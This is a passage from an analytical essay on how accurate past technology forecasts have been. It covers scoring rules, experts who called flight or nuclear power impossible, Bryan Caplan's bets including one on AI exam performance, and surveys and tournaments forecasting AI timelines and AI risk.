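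| Arb Research | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | The marker's judgement | About 50%, 50% and 35% |
| A blogger | Kurzweil | The marker's judgement | 7% |

The same forecast can count as a failure or a success depending on the scoring rule. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medical advances would be adding "more than a year every year" to human life expectancy. Life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and neither rate was close to one by 2011. The forecast scores 0 under a rule that requires the predicted event to happen on time. Kott and Perconti's most generous rule requires only that the research area was promising and made progress. Kurzweil had named genomics, among other fields, and researchers have made real advances in it since 2001, so the forecast would score 1 under that rule.

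Studies also differ in how they score cautious forecasts. Mullins excluded forecasts that said something "could" or "may" happen, while Kott and Perconti rewrote them as plain predictions. Mullins would therefore have excluded David Rose's 1968 forecast that fusion might reach the grid within 35 years, and Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a failure.

The difficulty of the predictions probably matters at least as much. A forecaster can score well by predicting that present trends will continue, and most of the studies have no way to correct for this. Inside knowledge matters too. An army officer who describes the weapons of 2020 may know which projects the army is already paying for, an advantage that a novelist writing about robots lacks. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which was right about 19 of the 28 predictions Mullins could check, may have benefited in the same way.

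### Muehlhauser's doubts

Muehlhauser, who had reviewed most of these studies and commissioned one himself, wrote in 2019 that it was hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are vague or give no probabilities, and some precise ones are nearly impossible to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since even the organisations behind the most prominent exercises seem never to have checked the results.

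He also objects that, without a randomised experiment or something close to it, a reader can't tell from a score whether a forecaster succeeded because of the method, the subject or luck. He adds that old exercises may differ too much from present ones to be a guide, because forecasters can now train themselves to judge their own confidence and know more about which methods work.

Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political judgement avoids most of these problems. Tetlock's questions had fixed sets of answers, so he could compare the experts with random guessing. But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and most of the "long-term" results covered three to five years. Accuracy fell over that period, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the study.

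These objections are good reasons not to treat 35 percent, or any other figure, as the chance that a new technology forecast will come true. They cast less doubt on the finding that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, because the overconfidence is too large for a few doubtful marks to explain. The most serious gap is the lack of a simple rule for comparison. Answering "no" for every innovation on Kahn and Wiener's list would have been right about 55 percent of the time.

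## How often forecasts of no change were right

A forecaster who was certain that none of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would arrive would have had a Brier score of 0.45. That is no better than Kahn and Wiener's own score would be if they were 90 percent sure that each innovation would arrive. So someone who doubted a technology that failed to arrive is not necessarily a good forecaster.

The most direct comparison of forecasts of change and no change is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which checked predictions by Americans against what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. The statistical test could have missed a real difference, but the result counts against the common assumption that "no change" is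 the safe answer.

Forecasts of little change were hard to get right in this period, because electricity, cars, aircraft and radio all spread during it. Forecasts of no change do better on short-term questions about quantities that move slowly, as in the tournament where a "no-change" rule beat individual forecasters. Selection probably matters too, because people seldom deny what nobody has promised, so the denials that survive in print mostly concern technologies that somebody had good reason to expect.

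Wise also found that expertise in a technology made no difference to accuracy, and that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Skeptics who accept that a machine will arrive but doubt that it will matter are therefore making the harder kind of forecast, as are enthusiasts who expect it to matter.

### Experts who said it could not be done

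Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, wrote in *McClure's* magazine in 1901 that an aircraft able to carry one man where he pleased "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, he asked in *The Independent* whether flight belonged to "that great class of problems with which man can never cope".

Newcomb based his doubts partly on scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. That is correct, but lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can compensate by flying about 41 percent faster. Wilbur Wright knew the problem closely and still misjudged the date. He later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

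In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", as *The Times* reported. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, which used far more energy than they released because most of the protons missed. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction sets off the next. Enrico Fermi's team ran one in Chicago in December 1942.

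Fermi was also doubtful. As Szilard remembered it, Fermi called a uranium chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and, when a colleague asked what that meant, said ten percent. Newcomb and Rutherford gave no probabilities. Fermi's estimate has a Brier score of 0.81, but one miss at 10 percent is no evidence of bad judgement.

Rutherford correctly judged the method he knew but wrongly generalised from it, and Dreyfus did much the same with rule-based computer programs. Newcomb has less excuse, because the Wrights used ordinary materials and a petrol engine.

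These forecasts are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often experts are wrong to call something impossible. In Tetlock's study of political forecasts, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 percent of the events that experts called impossible or nearly so happened, while more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. A firm "no" was therefore more reliable than a firm "yes", but much less reliable than the word "impossible" implies. The Brier score, where lower is better, hardly penalises this exaggeration. For events that happen 15 percent of the time, a forecast of zero scores 0.15 and a forecast of 15 percent scores 0.1275.

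Experts may do better on technology. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

### Official projections of solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, underestimated the growth of solar power for years, though it never called solar power impossible. In the main scenario of its *World Energy Outlook 2012*, world solar capacity grew from 67 gigawatts in 2011 to just over 600 in 2035. Actual capacity passed 600 gigawatts around the end of 2019 and was more than three times that by the end of 2024.

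The scenario implied average growth of about 22 gigawatts a year:

(600 − 67) ÷ 24 ≈ 22

Installers had added about 30 gigawatts in 2011, so the IEA was projecting fewer additions than if installers had kept to that pace. The IEA says its scenarios show only what would follow from particular policies and are not forecasts. That is a reasonable defense of one edition, but it is less convincing when the figures are too low in edition after edition, and many readers used them as forecasts anyway.

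For a growing technology, "no change" can mean that yearly installations stay level or that the growth rate does, and the two assumptions soon produce very different forecasts. Solar capacity grew by about 32 percent a year from 2011 to 2019, a rate that doubles it every two and a half years. But forecasts that assume growth will persist can also fail, as the nuclear forecasts of the 1970s did.

### Caplan's run of won bets

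The economist Bryan Caplan bets publicly against claims he finds exaggerated. By January 2020 he had won 20 bets out of 20, and Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the streak had reached 24 by the start of 2023.

A writer on Econlib, an economics site, called the 20–0 record "truly extraordinary". The odds against guessing 20 coin tosses in a row are more than a million to one, and the writer thought that Caplan's bets were, on average, close enough to even odds for the comparison to be useful. But the odds that two people agree on don't show how likely the outcome really was, and the chance of a perfect run depends heavily on that:

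| True chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Some of the bets were very safe. In 2007, Caplan bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next American president, according to a list he later published (Caplan 2016). He could expect a profit only if his chance of winning was above 99.5 percent. Dan Luu, the blogger who gave Caplan a perfect score, attributes Caplan's record to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of bad bets. That takes real skill, mostly in noticing other people's overconfidence.

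The blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* raises the general problem that people hear about only some bets. Caplan largely solves this problem by keeping a public inventory of his bets, but nobody can see the ones he declined. A reader of Caplan (2016) pointed out that someone who wins every time has probably passed up many bets he could have won.

Caplan's narrowest win shows how much a status-quo forecast can depend on its end date. In 2008 he bet that no large member country would leave the European Union before 2020. After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, commenters on one of his posts argued over whether he had already lost. Some defended him because his terms required Britain to actually leave, not just vote to leave. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so he won by 30 days, but his forecast would have been a poor guide for anyone planning for 2020.

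Few of these bets concerned new technology, so they are weak evidence about it. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his wagers, lists economic growth, climate change and college attendance as typical topics. It also quotes Caplan's 2020 remark that he would "almost surely" lose a bet eventually.

### The bet on AI and exams

After ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, Caplan (2023) wrote in *AI Bet!* that the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" was at least 95 percent. In January 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams.

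Caplan gave no count to support the 95 percent. Few of the scored collections of forecasts did that badly, though they were scored mostly on whether a technology arrived, not on whether it did what its promoters had said it would. In a comment on the post, a reader objected that anyone using such a base rate will always predict "no", nearly always be right, and "miss every transformative technology until it's too obvious to ignore".

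Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and enough for fourth place in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first suspected that his published answers were in the model's training data. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course, which had no earlier exams, and it got the highest mark (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

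Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of six exams has an independent 50 percent chance of an A, the chance of at least five A's is

(6 + 1) ÷ 64 ≈ 11%

so he was implicitly about 89 percent sure of winning. After GPT-4's result he put his chances at 10 to 15 percent. He did not concede, and the bet formally runs until 2029. Traders on the prediction market Manifold later gave him a 7 percent chance, according to a page of *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

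GPT-4's exam marks show that Caplan was wrong about how fast AI would improve. They are much weaker evidence against his 95 percent figure, which allows for one exception in 20 and also concerns what technologies deliver outside exams. He called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule.

Barnett himself misjudged the pace of AI. He and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of several milestones by the start of 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists some of them, including scores above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and above 90 percent on a set of mathematics problems. One of the two later wrote that his timelines had been "simply too long", and that past trends already implied they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math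 skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt has also conceded a bet, made after a discussion in March 2025, that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

Other skeptical forecasts about AI are still open. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer proposed a three-year bet that AI will not transform the economy. He wins only if all his conditions hold, including that no occupational category in the official American statistics loses half its jobs by 14 February 2029. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling thought that condition was rash because a tiny category could shrink that much. Apart from that condition, he gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. A long list of conditions can easily produce a figure like that even when each one looks safe, since ten independent conditions that are each 95 percent likely to hold will all hold only about 60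 percent of the time.

### Why caution scores well until it fails

Suppose two forecasters estimate, at the start of each decade, the chance that a technology will arrive during it. One says 5 percent every time and the other says 25 percent. If it arrives in the fourth decade, their average Brier scores are:

- 5 percent: (3 × 0.05² + 0.95²) ÷ 4 = 0.2275
- 25 percent: (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) ÷ 4 = 0.1875

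If the technology never arrives, the first forecaster scores 0.0025 and the second 0.0625, where lower is better. Their scores are the same during the 30 years before it arrives, so the more skeptical first forecaster looks 25 times better for all that time. Anyone choosing whom to trust at the end of that period would pick the first forecaster, who will have the larger error once the technology arrives.

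The 25 percent forecaster scores better than the 5 percent forecaster if the technology arrives within six decades, and worse if it takes longer. Over many technologies, the 25 percent forecaster scores better only if a technology arrives in a given decade more than 15 percent of the time.

The period a question covers also affects the scores. A steady 5 percent chance per decade amounts to 19 percent over 40 years, and 25 percent per decade amounts to 68 percent. On a single question about the whole 40 years, the forecaster who gave 5 percent per decade would score 0.66 if the technology arrived and 0.03 if it did not. The forecaster who gave 25 percent would score 0.10 if it arrived and 0.47 if it did not. Their scores differ much more than before, although their beliefs are the same.

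In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere writes that "predict no change" might do well "until it doesn't". He imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic pandemic, which would strike on average once in 50 years if the chance is annual. He argues that by the time it strikes, people who said 2 percent will have a worse record than people who said roughly zero. That is true just before the pandemic. If it strikes in the fiftieth year and that year is counted, the average squared error is 0.0196 for people who said 2 percent and 0.0200 for people who said zero. Even after 50 years of forecasts that include a catastrophe, the scores barely distinguish people who had the risk exactly right from those who ignored it.

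Sempere also worries that forecasters learn the wrong lesson from short-term questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule over a few months but may mislead over decades, especially for people who learned it when technology was comparatively stagnant. This could affect superforecasters' estimates about AI, though it doesn't show that those estimates are wrong.

Some status-quo forecasts can hardly fail in public, because nobody would be left on Earth to record the failure. In 2017, Caplan bet Yudkowsky that there would still be humans on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan has paid Colburn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if he wins. If he loses, it will be his first lost bet.

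## Surveys and tournaments in which people forecast AI

A bet such as Caplan's records the views of two people. Researchers have also collected forecasts about AI from much larger groups, and the target dates for some of those forecasts have now passed.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI published since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found the predictions by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

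Armstrong reduced each of these forecasts to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer when someone had asked several experts. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean either a range or a deadline.

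| Group | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |

The experts often disagreed by 50 years, and their predictions were spread out in almost the same way as those of journalists and amateurs. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had looked about as far ahead as the rest. Predicting AI in about 20 years makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, with little risk of embarrassment during their career. The predictions gave little support to another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

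Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates, which seems right. The resemblance to past failures is weaker evidence than it appears, because fifteen predictions are too few to reveal anything but a large difference, and a forecast can resemble a failed one and still come true. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a prediction of "in 20 years" made in 2010 will have been right, even though the same prediction was wrong in 1970.

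The sample is also narrow because it includes only people who chose to publish a date, and Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications didn't give one. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists, the largest group expected a wait of more than 50 years.

Armstrong and Sotala's better argument is that experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which takes work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom even try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Some forecasters in the database assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. They treated the problem as grind without showing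 that it needed no new ideas.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on various threats, including about 30 who specialised in AI. Participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and explain them in writing, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Karger and colleagues reported that neither side persuaded the other.

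The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for the long-range questions they asked participants to predict each other's answers as well as give their own, and rewarded those who predicted best. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts together, so they may have known each other's opinions, and the result doesn't necessarily mean that better forecasters were less worried.

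| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| First "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

"Extinction" included a fall in the human population to below 5,000. To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with a skilled questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. The experts' dates come from very few people. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI and only five answered the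 one about Bostrom.

The experts were also an unusual group. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which is plausible but which nobody tested.

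In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 31 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 1 percent. Samotsvety defined general AI differently from the tournament, and ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, but neither seems enough to explain the whole gap.

The very small probabilities deserve particular caution. When the organisers asked members of the public for extinction risks as odds, such as one in a million, the answers were about six orders of magnitude lower than when they asked for percentages. The effect on experts and superforecasters was probably smaller, because they are more used to probabilities, but the organisers had not measured it.

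Some answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the AI experts' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year was 15 percent by 2070 but only 5 percent by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later median could not have been lower if each expert had been consistent. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with medians of 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100.

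### How much the skeptics relied on history

Each team summarised its members' arguments. Skeptics appealed to history mostly when discussing whether advanced AI would arrive at all. Hadshar quotes four teams that mentioned failed AI predictions or the people who made them, including Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. One team wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Participants with shorter timelines replied that recent progress had been faster than experts predicted.

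Base rates appear less often in the arguments about extinction. One team used them, but most of the skeptical arguments were about logistics. Skeptics argued that an AI would have to find people in the Sahara, on small islands and in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to kill nearly everyone, and they saw no reason for it to make the effort. These arguments rest on assumptions about how an attack would unfold and draw little on the history of late or disappointing technologies. But Hadshar lists arguments without counting how many people relied on each, so McCluskey may still be right that memories of earlier hype had a strong influence.

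The later survey also shows that most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do once it existed, rather than when it would arrive. Superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and they raised this to 1 percent when told to assume that general AI would exist by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it.

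### The debate of 2023

The 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants who debated AI risk in spring 2023 were no easier to persuade. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the Forecasting Research Institute thinks misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

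The skeptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe barely changed, and the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20. The debate was only partly responsible for that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The skeptics put it at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. These skeptics believed that the world changes slowly, but mainly took this as a reason to expect the danger later.

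### Forecasts that have come due

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
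| Score on the MMLU knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they were surprised too. All four results stem from language models improving unexpectedly fast, so together they count for little more than a single observation. Multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results are independent.

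Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture.

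Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

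The forecast was too low, apparently by five years, but a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. Two or three problems account for most of the apparent leap.

The panel also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

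### Forecasters who were closer, or too bold

Other forecasters judged AI's pace much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was basically right on two tests, one of AI research tasks and one of hard mathematics, and fairly close on two more, one of computer use and one of fixing software. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a computer security test, perhaps because some respondents had not extended the existing trend.

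The people in this exercise looked ahead only about a year, which is easier than the three years between the tournament and the mathematics olympiad. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the 2025 forecasters erred in both directions, underestimating the growth of AI companies' revenue but overestimating how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its central events are still in the future, so nobody can yet judge whether it was right, but other forecasters began to doubt such early dates soon after it appeared. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) charts the dates given by several named forecasters. Of these, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their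 date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

These reversals are a reason to treat all such dates with caution. A forecaster who knows that next year's evidence will probably point to an earlier date should adopt an earlier date now, so revisions should be hard to predict. Groups that drift one way for a year and then the other may be reacting too strongly to the latest models. The *AI 2027* team's own dates changed less in the middle of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that they became slightly earlier. The team's model predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code, a milestone well short of a machine that can do every job.

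When the tournament closed in October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put general AI in 2040 under the more demanding of the site's two definitions. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog gives a median of February 2033 for general AI as of 4 September 2026. If that refers to the same question, the expected wait fell from about 18 years to six and a half in four years. The predicted date for fusion, by contrast, kept moving later.

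Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AI soon may be more interested in this one. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, all five types of expert it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years, though none of their forecasts seemed especially reliable.

### Current dates for general AI

In spring 2026 the institute's panel used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence. It required a commercial system to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

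The date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20 percent chance that the system does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast:

| By the end of | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By this calculation, the chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s. Combining medians this way gives only an approximation, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

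The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, so the question can be resolved, but the answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and post described in its *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had presented another question of this kind.

Earlier surveys of AI researchers gave later dates. Hadshar lists three from 2017 to 2019, with medians between 2060 and 2068. Respondents were predicting when machines could do every task better than people, or something close to it, which is a higher standard than the panel's. Some of the apparent shift from the 2060s to 2050 therefore comes from the change in definition.

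In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but they now expect general AI slightly sooner than experts do. Different people answered different questions, so this doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds. Better evidence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely effect by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They used a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New AI systems seem to have moved the superforecasters towards the experts in nine months, which months of argument in 2022 and 2023 had not done.

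### From benchmarks to the long run

The errors on benchmarks are good evidence that many superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly between 2022 and 2025. How much these forecasters should change a date decades away depends on what still has to happen. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 expected a certain test result in eight years and it came in four. If the rest of the path to advanced AI is more work of the same kind, the forecaster might also halve the original 38-year wait for it, moving the date from 2060 to 2041. But if the rest depends on an idea that nobody has had, fast progress on tests is weak evidence of when someone will have it.

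High scores also don't show that a system can do a whole job or that employers will use it. A skeptic who was wrong about the mathematics olympiad could still be right that AI will change the economy slowly. The superforecasters' average rating of AI's effect by 2040 has risen but is still below the level of electricity.

The link to extinction risk is weaker still. The institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, and found no consistent relation between accuracy and long-range estimates of risk. Most of those questions did not concern AI, so the institute could have missed a relation between accuracy on AI and views on AI risk. More questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom has said that general AI exists.

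Even the final outcome may tell us little about which forecasters were right. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether humanity's survival to 2100 would vindicate those who put the risk of extinction at 3 percent or those who put it at 0.4 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should then raise the probability of the lower one from 50 percent to about 50.7 percent.

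## What the record implies for claims that transformative AI is near

People who doubt that transformative AI is near often appeal to the history of technology. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Heralded revolutions usually fail to come on time.
2. Transformative AI is a heralded revolution.
3. So people should discount claims that it is near.

The conclusion follows only for someone who knows nothing more specific about AI. Most houses never catch fire, but a person who smells smoke has reason to think theirs might be on fire. The first premise is also about timing, so even if true, it gives no reason to think transformative AI will never come.

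### Do heralded revolutions usually come late?

In most of the scored collections of long-range forecasts, fewer than half of the forecasts came true. But most of these forecasts concern single innovations, such as new uses for lasers, and few concern changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. Such changes are too rare for anyone to calculate how often forecasts of them come true.

A poor hit rate may still be good enough to justify paying attention. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, makes this case. Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. He asked Arb Research to score Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because critics kept telling him that nobody can predict the distant future. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

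| Writer | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, if unclear cases count as misses | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 35% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 40% | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 28% | 1 of 17 (6%) |

These writers were guessing casually, whereas researchers have spent thousands of hours on forecasts of transformative AI, so Karnofsky expects the AI forecasts to be better. He thinks people should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously even if these forecasts are only as good as Heinlein's. He accepts that many past forecasters were overconfident, but not that they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

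Karnofsky is right that a chance of even 6 percent would justify some preparation for a change this large. But his evidence does little to show whether AI is near. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 were difficult, concerned technology alone, had a definite date and could be marked right or wrong. Eleven of those were right, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show much.

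The blogger who scored Kurzweil at 7 percent thinks Karnofsky grades too generously, for example by leaving out near misses, which the blogger would count as misses. The blogger's larger complaint is that people who forecast transformative AI share the habits of the futurists who did badly. They rely on one big idea, extend an exponential trend without expert knowledge of what drives it, and then attach a probability to the result.

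The blogger's main example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which put the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2055 and 80 percent by 2100. He points out that the answer can range from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes after 2025, and that nobody with deep knowledge of chips had estimated that input. A model can look precise while relying on a guess, and he thinks it would be more honest to state the guess openly.

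This is a good criticism of the model, but a weaker reason to expect AI to be late. Bad inputs can make a predicted date too late as easily as too early, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on every test that was resolved. The blogger found that accurate predictors had deep knowledge of their subject. In AI, many people with that knowledge work for companies that profit from excitement about AI, so their forecasts are hard to accept without some discount.

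### Is AI just another heralded revolution?

Experts and companies have heralded transformative AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that AI's record of failed promises is more limited than skeptics often claim. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failure. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which companies wanted for narrow tasks.

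The published forecasts are also less independent than they look. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts by individuals and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. If the members of a group share an assumption that proves wrong, their failed forecasts together provide little more evidence than a single failed forecast would.

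The roboticist Rodney Brooks saw a more regular cycle. His magazine column *AI: great expectations* (Brooks, 1988) described high hopes for factory robots, then expert systems, then neural networks, each followed by more modest success. One of his examples was a Stanford professor who predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English.

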